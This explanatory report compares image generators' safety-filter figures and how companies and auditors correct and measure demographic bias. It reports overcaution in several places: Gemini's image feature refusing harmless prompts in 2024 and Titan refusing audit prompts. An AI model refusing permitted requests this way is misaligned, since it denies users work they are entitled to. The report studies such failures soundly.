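| OpenAI, 4o image generation | March 2025 | 97.1% safe with all safeguards | Thousands of human red-team conversations | Not stated | Yes: 14.4% |
| OpenAI, Images 2.0, standard mode | April 2026 | 0.9% unsafe; 3.9% missed | 3,112 pictures from hostile prompts | All pictures; rule-breaking pictures | No |
| OpenAI, Images 2.5 | September 2026 | 1.09% and 1.41% unsafe | Fixed hostile set, size not stated | All prompts | No |
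| AWS, Nova Canvas | July 2025 | 98.8% blocked | About 3,000 harmful prompts | Harmful prompts | Yes: 1.9% on short prompts |
| AWS, Titan Image Generator | Undated | 78.9% recall | About 2,000 prompts | Toxic prompts | Yes: 8.4% on captions (version 2) |
| Google, Imagen 4 | May 2025 | Comparison with Imagen 3 only | Internal development tests | None | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | June 2026 | None in the image model's card | Types of test listed | None | No |
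| Microsoft, MAI-Image-2.6 | September 2026 | Comparison with prior version only | Adversarial scenarios | None | No |
| Adobe, Midjourney, xAI | – | Unclear | Unclear | – | Unclear |

### Why the rates do not give a ranking

Amazon's 98.8% and OpenAI's 99.1% measure different things. Amazon's is the share of harmful prompts its service blocked. OpenAI's is the share of hostile prompts that ended without an unsafe picture, either because the prompt was blocked or because the model drew something harmless. In OpenAI's September test, Images 2.0 blocked only 23.1% of hostile prompts, which would have been its score by Amazon's measure, but it showed an unsafe picture on only 1.64% of them.

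The overall rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Sunburst showed unsafe pictures for 0.36% of the hate prompts and 2.86% of the wrongdoing prompts, an eightfold difference. A company could lower its overall rate considerably, without changing its product, by testing more hate prompts and fewer wrongdoing prompts.

Each company also grades its filters against its own rules. AWS designed Nova Canvas to deter pictures of public figures, whereas OpenAI allowed adult public figures in 4o image generation unless they opted out. If both services refused to draw a harmless cartoon of a president, AWS could count that as a success and OpenAI as an over-refusal. A company with looser rules can also report fewer violations for the same pictures.

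A fair ranking would require the same prompts, rules and grader for every service, and a matching set of harmless requests to measure over-refusal. It would also have to specify how prompts reach the image generator, because OpenAI's figures for 4o changed substantially when it added the chat model to the filters.

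## How companies try to correct demographic bias

The main corrections companies have documented are adding details to prompts that don't specify a person's gender or race, and changing what the image model learns in training. OpenAI's latest published figures, from March 2025, show less bias in 4o image generation than in DALL·E 3. But 79% of 4o's pictures of one person still showed a man, and more than half of the test prompts produced only one gender in 20 attempts. OpenAI's release post for ChatGPT Images 1.5 and its system cards for 2.0 and 2.5 include no bias results. There is no agreed target for the mix of people a generator should draw, and correction can go too far. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from drawing people after it produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers.

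### Adding details to the prompt

In July 2022, OpenAI introduced a technique intended to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population. According to *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, OpenAI applied it "at the system level" when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without specifying race or gender. The announcement doesn't explain how the technique worked. Either adding words to the prompt or generating several pictures and choosing a varied set would be consistent with the description.

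The only published result is that users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. Since the new rate can't exceed 100%, the old one was at most about 8%, so the uncorrected pictures must have looked very uniform. The new rate could still be low, because an increase from 1% to 12% is also twelvefold. Pictures can also look diverse to users without matching the world's population.

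In an early trial of DALL·E 3, OpenAI found that the people in the model's pictures were mostly white, young and female. ChatGPT already wrote the prompts for DALL·E 3, so the company changed ChatGPT's instructions to make it describe people more diversely when a request didn't specify their gender or race. This correction leaves the image model unchanged, and it works because DALL·E 3 follows specific descriptions fairly closely.

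The result depends heavily on how many of the open prompts the rewriting catches. If it catches a share r of them and asks for a woman in half of those, then:

share of women = r × 50% + (1 − r) × share of women without rewriting

Suppose the uncorrected model draws women in 10% of its pictures of doctors, and rewriting a prompt raises that to 50%. Women then appear in 46% of all the pictures if the system rewrites 90% of the prompts, and in 34% if it rewrites 60%.

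OpenAI tested six versions of the rewriting. In some, a second language model rewrote ChatGPT's prompt before DALL·E 3 received it:

| ChatGPT's instructions | Second rewriting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 60.8 |
| Original | GPT-4 | 71.6 |
| Original | GPT-3.5, trained for the task | 71.1 |
| Tuned for diversity | None (the version launched) | 64.0 |
| Tuned for diversity | GPT-4 | 75.3 |
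| Tuned for diversity | GPT-3.5, trained for the task | 77.1 |

Each score combines accuracy on several tasks that represent the company's idea of good rewriting. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another, so a score of 77.1 doesn't mean that 77% of the pictures were unbiased.

On OpenAI's own test, the launched version gained 3.2 points over the original, while the best version gained 16.3. OpenAI passed over the better versions to keep the system fast and simple, since a second rewriting makes every user wait for another language model before image generation starts. That may have been a sensible product decision, but it means that the bias in DALL·E 3 at launch was partly the result of choosing speed and simplicity over a better method the company already had.

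### Where rewriting goes wrong

Prompt rewriting meant to fill in under-specified descriptions of people can also add people or human traits where they don't belong, which OpenAI calls over-grounding. In one of its examples, a scene of tiny potato kings in a palace built of golden potatoes, rewriting added a middle-aged Filipino man with curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles to the "potato citizens".

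An added word can also change more than the person it describes. Adding only the word "Japanese" to a prompt for an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park also changed the blurred park behind him. In a concert scene, describing the guitarist as Asian made the violinist look Asian too, although the prompt did not specify the violinist's race. Describing the guitarist as African did not have the same effect.

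Rewriting users' prompts can have side effects because it can't remove the image model's own associations. DALL·E 3 often drew deaf people with something over their ears and blind people with something over their eyes. If ChatGPT had mentioned deaf and blind people more often when rewriting prompts, users would have seen more of these clichés. DALL·E 3 also tended to give people conventionally attractive faces and bodies, and specifying race and gender doesn't fix that.

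*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a research survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), calls prompt changes a "superficial patch" because the model's bias remains and can reappear wherever someone uses the model without the added words. This problem seems less serious for a closed service that always rewrites prompts, because users can't bypass that step. It matters more if the company offers the same model through several routes with different safeguards, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 3.

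### Gemini in February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini app in early February 2024 and stopped it from generating pictures of people about three weeks later. Gemini's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and its apparent refusal to draw white people, outraged many people, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024).

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gives Google's explanation. Raghavan, then a senior vice president, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Two things went wrong:

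1. The tuning didn't account for prompts that should clearly not produce a range of people.
2. Over time, the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

The first problem explains the images of soldiers and Vikings. The second, over-refusal, could explain the missing pictures of white people. Google had to fix both because a generator that depicts history accurately can still refuse harmless requests.

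The first problem is difficult because prompts that need opposite treatment can look alike. This table sets out the results that Raghavan says users should get:

| Prompt | Desired result | What the correction should do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone walking a dog | Probably a range of people | Vary their appearance |
| "A white veterinarian with a dog" | The person requested | Nothing |
| People in a particular historical or cultural setting | People who fit the setting | Nothing, even if the prompt names no race |

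A program could separate prompts that name a race from those that don't by searching for words such as "white". But this search wouldn't distinguish "a German soldier in 1943" from "a firefighter", since neither names a race. The system needs some knowledge of history to treat them differently. Turning off the correction for every historical prompt would also be wrong, since many past societies were racially mixed.

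Raghavan identifies the image model as Imagen 2 but doesn't specify whether the tuning involved rewriting prompts, training the model further or both. People sometimes cite the case as a failure of prompt rewriting, which is plausible but goes beyond Google's explanation.

### What replaced it

Gemini began generating pictures of people again about six months later, using a new model, Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini*, from August 2024, announced early access for paying subscribers, starting in English. Google credited the return to technical improvements, better test sets, red teaming and clear product principles. Gemini still didn't support photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any depictions of minors.

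The *Imagen 3* report describes two ways Google measured bias in the model. During development, Google used general prompts that called for people. Later, a separate team generated 100 pictures for each of 140 professions. Classifiers then estimated each person's gender, age and skin tone, the last on the ten-point Monk scale, where 1 is the lightest.

| Test | Result | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
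| General prompts | People who looked feminine | 32.7% | 37.5% |
| General prompts | Prompts that gave only one gender | 50.0% | 15.5% |
| General prompts | Prompts that gave only one skin-tone group | 25.9% | 19.7% |
| Professions | People who looked feminine | 30% | 36% |
| Professions | Lightest skin, 1 to 3 | 71% | 59% |
| Professions | Darkest skin, 9 to 10 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Professions | Women who looked under 35 | 94% | 86% |
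| Professions | Men who looked under 35 | 64% | 60% |

Imagen 3 was less skewed on every measure listed, but some of the remaining gaps are large. In the profession test, people with the darkest skin made up 0.3% of the results, or roughly 40 people in 14,000 pictures. Women still looked much younger than men.

On the general prompts, the overall share of women rose by only five percentage points, while the share of prompts that produced only one gender fell by more than two-thirds. The second change is probably more important, because a generator that always draws engineers as men and nurses as women can have a perfect overall balance if the test has equal numbers of each prompt. Google says it wanted to avoid rewarding a biased model this way.

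The report also covers the kind of error that led to the pause. Testers looked for mismatches between the people in a picture and the group the prompt named or implied, including groups defined by history or culture. They found that the model's pictures matched what users would expect. Google doesn't give the number of prompts or an error rate for this check, so it is weaker evidence than the profession test.

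In Google's test, Imagen 2 gave 71% of people the lightest skin tones, yet the Gemini feature that used Imagen 2 had become notorious for the opposite error. This suggests that the overcorrection came from something Google added for the Gemini app, perhaps prompt rewriting, although Google may have tested a different version of Imagen 2. Testing only the image model can therefore miss corrections made elsewhere in the service, including excessive ones.

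### Correction by further training

A company can also change the image model itself so that it draws a more varied mix of people without extra words in the prompt. The *Imagen 3* report says Google reviewed how the model's training data represented people and added computer-written captions to cover a broader range of concepts. The report doesn't say how much either step contributed to the better results.

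In March 2025, OpenAI said that in the coming months it would add more diverse examples to the data for 4o's post-training, the stage that follows a model's main training. It is unclear whether the company did so, or whether that helped.

Researchers have published more detail on training a model towards a chosen mix. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023) corrected Stable Diffusion, an open model, for both gender and race. Smith and colleagues describe its method as a small adjustment to the model, guided by a measure of how far its pictures are from a target distribution. In outline, this kind of training works as follows:

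1. The model draws a batch of pictures for a prompt such as "a doctor".
2. A classifier estimates the gender and race of each person.
3. A program compares the batch with the target. If 18 of 20 doctors are men and the target is half, it marks eight of the men for change.
4. Training adjusts the model so that pictures like those eight come out as women, while trying to keep everything else the same.
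5. The process repeats with other prompts.

The adjustment can be small because of a technique called low-rank adaptation. Instead of changing a large table of weights W directly, the developer leaves it alone and trains two narrow tables, B and A, whose product has the same size:

new weights = W + B × A

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, they hold only 8,000 between them. This makes training much cheaper, but the developer still needs access to the model's weights, so only the company or its partners can train a closed generator this way.

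This method can fail in several ways. If the classifier mistakes men with long hair for women, the model may learn to draw more men with long hair instead of more women. A correction trained on prompts about professions may not work for a prompt such as "a person at a bus stop", or it may wrongly alter pictures of the founding fathers. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* checks for unwanted changes by comparing the original and corrected models on general prompts, including one for the sea monster Cthulhu playing with toys.

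Other research methods act between the prompt and the picture. An image model first turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and a developer can try to remove the part of a list that corresponds to gender:

corrected list = v − (v · g) × g

Here v is the list of numbers for a word such as "doctor", g is a direction that separates male words from female ones, scaled to length 1, and v · g measures how far v points in that direction. After the correction, the list for "doctor" no longer points towards either gender along g. But the network that draws the picture may have learned its own link between doctors and men, which this step does not remove.

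A developer can also steer the denoising in a diffusion model towards a target demographic mix. This gives finer control but slows image generation. OpenAI used this kind of steering in DALL·E 3 to avoid sexual imagery, but didn't report using it to correct demographic bias.

Smith and colleagues found no standard test for comparing these methods, so it is hard to tell which works best. They warn that studies often use measures that hide damage elsewhere, and argue that a proper comparison would also cover picture quality, how closely the picture follows the prompt, results on unfamiliar subjects, and side effects. By that standard, OpenAI's six rewriting scores are also incomplete, since they don't measure how often each version produced something like the potato citizens.

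It is also unclear which methods, if any, Adobe and Amazon use to correct bias in their own generators. Adobe leaves bias tests of partner models to the companies that make them, but this doesn't show what it does for its own Firefly models. Amazon's filter test used requests that specified what kinds of people to draw, so it can't show whom Titan draws when a request doesn't specify.

### OpenAI's figures for DALL·E 3 and 4o

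The most detailed bias results from any of these companies are in the addendum that OpenAI published with 4o image generation in March 2025. It used prompts for single people, such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", and prompts for groups, such as three construction workers. These are the results for single people, except for the last line, which comes from a separate test:

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
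|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Match with historically or otherwise fixed demographics | 92% | 97% |

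OpenAI concludes that 4o is less biased on all its metrics. This is true of the summary measures, but not every group's share rose. The share of people OpenAI's classifier labeled East Asian fell from 7% to 2% in images of one person and from 13% to 4% in images of groups. Neither model produced a measurable share of people with very dark skin. Most of the increase in racial variety came from more pictures of Black people.

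The DALL·E 3 results also raise doubts about how well OpenAI's prompt rewriting worked. The test seems to have gone through ChatGPT, because some prompts, according to a footnote, never led to a request to DALL·E 3. If the rewriting was still active, the service drew men 86% of the time and white people 90% of the time even with it. This fits the small gain in the 2023 comparison, although OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT's instructions since then.

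The people in DALL·E 3's trial pictures in 2023 were mostly women, whereas those in this 2025 test were mostly men. Both results can be right, because each applies only to the prompts used. The trial pictures came from users' own requests, many of which may have specified women, while the 2025 prompts were written to leave gender open.

Group pictures were much more balanced. With 4o, 56% of the people in them were male, and every group prompt produced more than one gender across repeated attempts. A model may vary people more easily within a picture than between separate pictures, because it can take the first construction worker into account when it generates the third. With separate requests for "a doctor", it has no record of the doctors it generated for other users, and it may produce the most typical one each time.

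The last line of the table shows how often the models made the kind of mistake that embarrassed Google. OpenAI used prompts for which it expected no demographic variation, such as "the founding fathers", and counted how often the people in the images matched its expectations. Mismatches fell from 8% to 3%. 4o was also more varied on open prompts, so a generator can improve at both tasks. The company doesn't give the number of prompts, and a 97% match rate on a short list of famous examples may not hold for more obscure ones. If a user explicitly asks for an inaccurate version, OpenAI wants the model to comply.

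### What entropy and heterogeneity measure

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a set of results is spread over categories. OpenAI describes a version that runs from 0, when every result is in one category, to 1, when all categories are equally common. For k categories with shares p₁ to pₖ, the standard formula is:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

A category with a share of zero adds nothing. With two genders, an even split gives 1 and a 90/10 split gives 0.47.

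At first sight, 4o's gender entropy doesn't fit its 79/21 split between men and women:

H = −(0.79 × log₂ 0.79 + 0.21 × log₂ 0.21) ≈ 0.74

The reported figure is 0.27, probably because OpenAI calculated entropy separately for each prompt and then took the average. OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly, but it says it computed probabilities for sets of images from the same prompt.

The difference between the two figures shows where the variety lies. Here are two imaginary generators, each tested on 100 prompts:

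| Generator | Overall split | Average entropy per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Draws 79% men and 21% women for every prompt | 79/21 | 0.74 |
| Draws only men for 79 prompts and only women for the other 21 | 79/21 | 0 |

At 0.27, 4o is closer to the second generator. This suggests that most individual prompts gave nearly all men or nearly all women, and that much of the overall mix came from differences between prompts. This is an inference from the published averages, because OpenAI gives no results for individual prompts.

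The other gender measure supports this reading. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times and called the results heterogeneous if more than one gender appeared. With 4o, only 46% of the prompts for single people met this standard. The other 54% gave the same gender all 20 times, so their entropy is zero. If both measures use the same pictures, the heterogeneous prompts must average about 0.27 / 0.46 ≈ 0.59 to produce the overall average of 0.27. A split of 17 to 3 has about that entropy, so even these prompts typically gave results that were far from balanced.

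Race seems to have varied more than gender among images generated from the same prompt. The overall racial shares for 4o have an entropy of about 0.53 if the formula uses all seven of OpenAI's racial categories, compared with the reported 0.36.

Heterogeneity is an easy test to pass. If a prompt has a 5% chance of producing a woman and otherwise produces a man, the probability of at least one woman in 20 pictures is:

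1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

| Chance of a woman in each picture | Chance that 20 pictures include both genders |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 99% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% |

The measure is useful for finding prompts whose pictures almost never vary, but it hardly distinguishes a 20% share from a 50% share. It also depends on the number of pictures generated. With 100 pictures instead of 20, a prompt with a 5% chance of showing a woman in each picture would count as heterogeneous 99% of the time.

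Google's and OpenAI's figures for gender aren't comparable. Imagen 3 showed only one gender for 15.5% of its prompts and 4o for 54%, but the prompts differed, and the *Imagen 3* report doesn't give the number of pictures per prompt. If Google drew more pictures for each prompt, Imagen 3 would look more varied for that reason alone.

### No bias results for later versions

OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), the release post for version 1.5, covers editing, text, speed and price. It mentions better rendering of many small faces but not the demographics of the people shown. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* links to a system card for the March 2025 model but only to the release post for version 1.5, so version 1.5 may never have had a system card.

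OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 have no demographic results either. The 2.5 card, dated 8 September 2026, divides its safety results into nine policy areas, including hate and extremism. These results measure whether the service produces forbidden pictures, so a service that drew every doctor as a white man could still get a perfect score.

OpenAI may still be testing and correcting for bias internally. In 2025, it described its evaluation as a way to track progress. But outsiders can't tell from these documents whether 4o's gender imbalance has shrunk or grown, and the published figures describe a model that had been followed by three newer versions by September 2026. Version 2.6 came out on 4 November 2026 and has its own card, so the gap in the earlier cards doesn't show what OpenAI reports about that version. By then, according to OpenAI, people were making 4 billion images a week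 with its services.

### Which mix of people is right?

Every correction needs a target, and the choice makes a large difference. Take an invented job in which women are 30% of workers worldwide and 10% in the user's country, while an uncorrected model draws women 2% of the time:

| Target | Women in 100 pictures |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 |
| Real-world shares | 30 |
| Shares in the user's country | 10 |
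| No intervention | 2 |

**Equal shares** require no employment statistics and treat no group as the default. For gender, this target usually means half men and half women. For race, the shares depend on the list of categories. With OpenAI's seven, each would get about 14%, and splitting one category in two would change every group's share. Equal shares can also misrepresent the facts, for example by suggesting that a profession has already overcome its exclusion of women.

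Developers can also aim to match each group's real-world share. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which skewed images changed people's beliefs about how common different groups are, which is a reason to keep the images accurate. But a developer has to choose a country and a year, and employment figures don't cover prompts such as "a happy person". This target also reproduces existing inequality. If few women work in a job because employers shut them out, the images will keep presenting it as a man's job.

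In March 2025, OpenAI said it eventually wanted images from open-ended prompts to be more "localized" to where the user is. Someone in Nairobi who asks for a picture of a doctor for a clinic leaflet probably wants one who looks like someone from there. However, a designer in Nairobi may be working for a client in Brazil, and members of a small local minority would rarely see people like themselves in the images. The service would also have to know or guess the user's location.

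**No intervention** leaves the user's prompt unchanged and avoids mistakes like the potato citizens and Gemini's soldiers. Users who want a particular kind of person can ask for one. But the uncorrected mix of people depends on which pictures the company collected and which ones its filters removed, so it isn't neutral. Filtering can create bias, as OpenAI found with DALL·E 2. A model may also exaggerate the imbalance in its data. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which "engineer" produced about 10% women, although women made up 25% of the training examples.

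OpenAI's stated aim has changed. In 2022, it wanted to reflect the world's population. In 2023, it accepted that its choices might not match any particular region, and by 2025 it said its data didn't imply a single "correct" balance. Google argues that because its audience is worldwide, users may want to see a range of people, and says its pictures should reflect that anyone can be a doctor or a nurse. Neither company gives target percentages for demographic groups.

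Researchers often state a demographic target, such as an even split or a match with employment statistics. In their survey, Smith and colleagues found these targets "largely undefended" because studies didn't explain why they would be fair. Smith and colleagues also warn that a generator can reach a 50/50 split and still serve one group worse. For example, if Imagen 3 had generated equal numbers of men and women in each profession, 86% of the women would still have looked under 35, compared with 60% of the men.

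A target also needs a tolerance, or nobody can say whether a generator has met it. Smith and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming a system is fair set the acceptable deviation in advance and allow for sampling error. With 100 pictures per profession, as in Google's test, a generator that has an even chance of drawing a woman each time will usually produce between 40% and 60% women. If the tolerance were two percentage points, that generator would fail most of the time by chance.

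The choice of target matters most when a generator is already fairly balanced. People could reasonably disagree about whether 4o's group pictures, in which 56% of the people are men, need correcting. Its pictures of single people are hard to defend under any target except no intervention, because more than half of the prompts gave the same gender 20 times in a row. Even for a job in which only 10% of workers are women, a generator that matched the real share would draw 20 men in a row only about 12% of the time.

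## How outsiders measure demographic bias

Independent audits show that commercial image generators draw some genders and races far more often than others when a prompt specifies neither, and that the skew differs between products. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 70.6% of its pictures for four neutral prompts, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew women in 93.7%. Software classed about 96% of all the people as white. The gender split also varied greatly with the prompt's wording, as GPT Image 1.5 drew men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" and 27.5% of the time for "someone".

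These results come from a black-box audit, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs. A bias audit has five steps:

1. Choose prompts that leave open the characteristic of interest, such as gender.
2. Send each prompt many times.
3. Label the people in the pictures.
4. Choose a baseline, such as equal shares or employment statistics.
5. Test whether the gap between the pictures and the baseline is larger than chance would produce.

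The method comes largely from *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023), which compared DALL·E 2 with two versions of Stable Diffusion. The researchers asked each system for portraits of people in 146 occupations and compared the results with US labor statistics. In the middle fifth of occupations, ranked by the share of women, 47% of real workers were women. The share of pictures resembling those the systems made for prompts about women was 32% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and only 6% for DALL·E 2, although OpenAI had announced a diversity correction for DALL·E 2 the year before.

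### Choosing the prompts

The January 2026 figures come from Balestri's *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). He sent each of four prompts to each model 400 times, producing 3,200 pictures. Each prompt ended with "photorealistic" to get lifelike faces instead of drawings.

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
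| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

The 70.6% for GPT Image 1.5 depends heavily on which phrases Balestri included. Without "someone" it would be 85%, and with only "a person" and "someone" it would be 46%. Gemini generated mostly women for every phrase. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for male bias in its training data, but no one can confirm this from the pictures.

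Even words that seem irrelevant can affect the result. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, began every prompt with "color portrait photograph of a". They expected "person" to produce mostly men, but across three generators 73% of the pictures showed women. They suggest that models may associate colorful portraits with women. This table gives the share of women for each prompt, with 64 pictures behind each figure:

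| Generator | "person" | "warm person" | "competent person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 48% | 45% | 28% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84% | 88% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 88% | 81% | 0% |

Adding the word "competent" cut the share of women from 73% to 23%. This is more convincing evidence of bias than the overall share of women, because the prompts were otherwise identical. The result for "warm" is harder to interpret, because the researchers meant "friendly" but a generator might draw someone dressed for cold weather.

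Prompts that specify who should appear can show how a generator depicts such people, but not how often it would draw them if the prompt didn't specify them. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) covered 27 systems, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. Its main set of prompts combined 14 ethnic or national terms, two sexes and eight occupations, as in "a Korean female lawyer", with five pictures for each combination. To study the generators' defaults, the audit also used prompts that left out one of the terms.

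Refusals can distort an audit. For *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) sent 75 prompts about people at work to each of 13 commercial models. Amazon's Titan Image Generator refused nine, most of them requests for authority figures. If those prompts would have produced mainly men, the remaining pictures understate Titan's share of men.

### How many pictures are enough?

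With n pictures and an observed share p, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For "a person", GPT Image 1.5 drew men 63.7% of the time. With Balestri's 400 pictures, the margin is:

1.96 × √(0.637 × 0.363 / 400) ≈ 4.7 percentage points

The model's underlying rate is probably between 59% and 68%. With only 20 pictures, the margin of error would be about 21 points and the range would be 43% to 85%, so an auditor couldn't rule out an even split. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures.

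The formula assumes that the pictures are independent. Separate API requests should come close to meeting this assumption, but repeated requests in one chat may not, because the chat model can take earlier requests into account.

The margin of error also covers only the prompts in the test, so Balestri's results are precise for four phrases but much less precise for neutral prompts in general. If the four phrases were a random sample of all such prompts, the margin on GPT Image 1.5's average of 70.6% would be about 52 points, because results varied so much between phrases. Testing more phrases would reduce that margin, but generating thousands more pictures for the same four would hardly change it.

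Auditors with a limited budget have to choose between more prompts and more pictures per prompt. Contreras made one picture per prompt with each model, which can show how a model treats a group of 25 occupations but not how it treats any one of them. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) lists nine earlier audits, in which the number of pictures per prompt ranged from 6 to 10,000.

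### Labeling people who don't exist

A generated person has no actual gender or race, so a label can only record how the person looks to someone. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) makes this explicit. It compares each generated face with photographs of real people who stated their own race and gender, and finds the group the face most resembles.

Software can label thousands of pictures cheaply. Balestri used DeepFace, a free face-analysis program. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested such tools on images generated from prompts such as "a group of three Black women", for which the correct labels should be known. On 1,832 faces, DeepFace identified race correctly 88% of the time and gender 93%. Two alternatives, FairFace and CLIP, scored 95% to 96% on race and over 99% on gender. This test may overstate the accuracy of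 all three, because a generator asked explicitly for a Black woman may draw a more typical face than it would otherwise.

Labeling errors can hide part of a bias. Suppose the true share of men is p, and the software correctly labels a share s of the men and a share t of the women. Then:

observed share of men = s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)

If a classifier labels 93% of men and 93% of women correctly, a generator that draws 10% men will appear to draw about 16%. The measured difference between two prompts shrinks to 86% of its true size but keeps its direction, as long as the error rates are the same for both prompts. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, a 2026 study of how emotion words affect generated faces, relies on similar reasoning. It warns that systematic labeling errors could affect its comparison with the world's population. It found more support for its comparisons between emotions,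 because FairFace made similar errors for each emotion.

DeepFace probably identified gender in Balestri's portraits with more than 93% accuracy. A program that mislabeled 7% of each gender could never report more than 93% men or 93% women, but he found 99.2% men for one prompt and 99.5% women for another. The results offer no similar reassurance about race. If DeepFace tends to label light-skinned Latino or Middle Eastern people as white, the true share of white people is below 96%.

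**People** can use context that software misses, but they also disagree. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between labelers, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Weinmann and a colleague both labeled a fifth of the sample and agreed on gender in every picture. Race is harder to label, and two members of Mucher's team reached a kappa of 0.79 on 300 pictures. Their agreement with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model that labeled the full set, averaged 0.72.

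Agreement among all three was lowest for the Hispanic category, at 0.46. Most disagreements were over whether a person looked Hispanic or white, and Gemini chose Hispanic more often than the human labelers did. Since Hispanic people can have any appearance, better software may not solve this problem.

Some researchers avoid assigning labels to individuals. Luccioni and colleagues generated pictures from 68 prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, such as "a Latinx woman at work", and used a program to sort the pictures into 24 clusters by similarity. They then checked which clusters the occupation pictures most resembled. This method doesn't require identifying anyone's race, but its results are harder to explain to the public than "6% women", and they still depend on how the program measures similarity.

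In spring 2024, AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, made 8,700 pictures of German candidates for the European Parliament with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6 and Stable Diffusion XL. It published the pictures for people to browse but declined to count the people shown by demographic group. Kayser-Bril (2024) explains in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* that automated labels for age, gender and race would have compounded the problem of bias.

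This approach picked up patterns that a count of men and women would miss. Female politicians looked young, white and thin, while male politicians were often in their 50s with a beard and a large chin. The generators put some women in headscarves based only on their names and associated some names with angry, almost violent people. However, without counts, Kayser-Bril's impression that DALL·E was the most stereotypical of the three is hard to check.

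### Measuring skin tone

Measuring skin tone avoids racial categories, but the color of a pixel depends on the light as well as the skin. Balestri's program tried to separate them:

1. It evened out extreme contrast, then blended the result with the original picture.
2. It treated the brightest part of the background as white and corrected the colors of the whole picture to match.
3. It located the face and kept only areas of skin, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips.
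4. It grouped the remaining pixels by color and averaged the largest groups, so that small highlights and shadows had little influence.
5. It matched this average to the closest color on several skin-tone scales.

The last step needs a measure of how different two colors look. A common system describes each color by its lightness L, its position a between green and red, and its position b between blue and yellow. In its simplest form, the difference is:

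difference = √((L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²)

Balestri used a refined version of this formula. His scales included the ten-point Monk scale and the six Fitzpatrick types, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The Fitzpatrick types originally described how skin reacts to sunlight, and they distinguish light tones better than dark ones.

Generators often use warm, cinematic light, which makes skin measure darker than it would in neutral light. An audit that doesn't correct for this could undercount people with light skin. But the correction can fail when the brightest part of the background isn't white. If the brightest part is an orange sunset, the program will remove too much orange from the face.

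The people generated by GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini differed far more in skin tone than in racial label. DeepFace labeled 96.9% of those from GPT Image 1.5 and 95.9% of those from Gemini as white. About 92% of the GPT pictures showed people with skin of Fitzpatrick type I or II, the two lightest types, compared with about 55% of the Gemini pictures.

Make-up might explain part of this gap. Balestri noticed that women often wore blush or warm-toned make-up on their cheeks, which the program measured as skin, and Gemini drew far more women. But if make-up had a large effect, GPT Image 1.5's average Monk score should have been clearly higher for "someone", which produced mostly women, than for "a human being", which produced almost only men. The scores were 3.42 and 3.50, respectively.

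Race labels and skin-tone measurements sometimes conflict. DeepFace labeled 38 of the people in GPT Image 1.5's 1,600 pictures as Black, but only four of the pictures had skin that measured type IV or darker. At least 34 of those 38 people therefore had skin that measured type III or lighter. The model may have drawn light-skinned Black people, DeepFace may have mislabeled them, or the color correction may have lightened their skin too much. An auditor would need to look at the pictures to find out.

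Mucher and colleagues tried to control the lighting through the prompt by asking for a standard ID photo with a neutral expression and a clean background. This makes faces easier to measure, but few users write prompts like that.

### Choosing a baseline

A prompt like "a person" has no obvious baseline, because it doesn't say which population the person comes from. Mucher and colleagues used prompts for which US demographic data exist:

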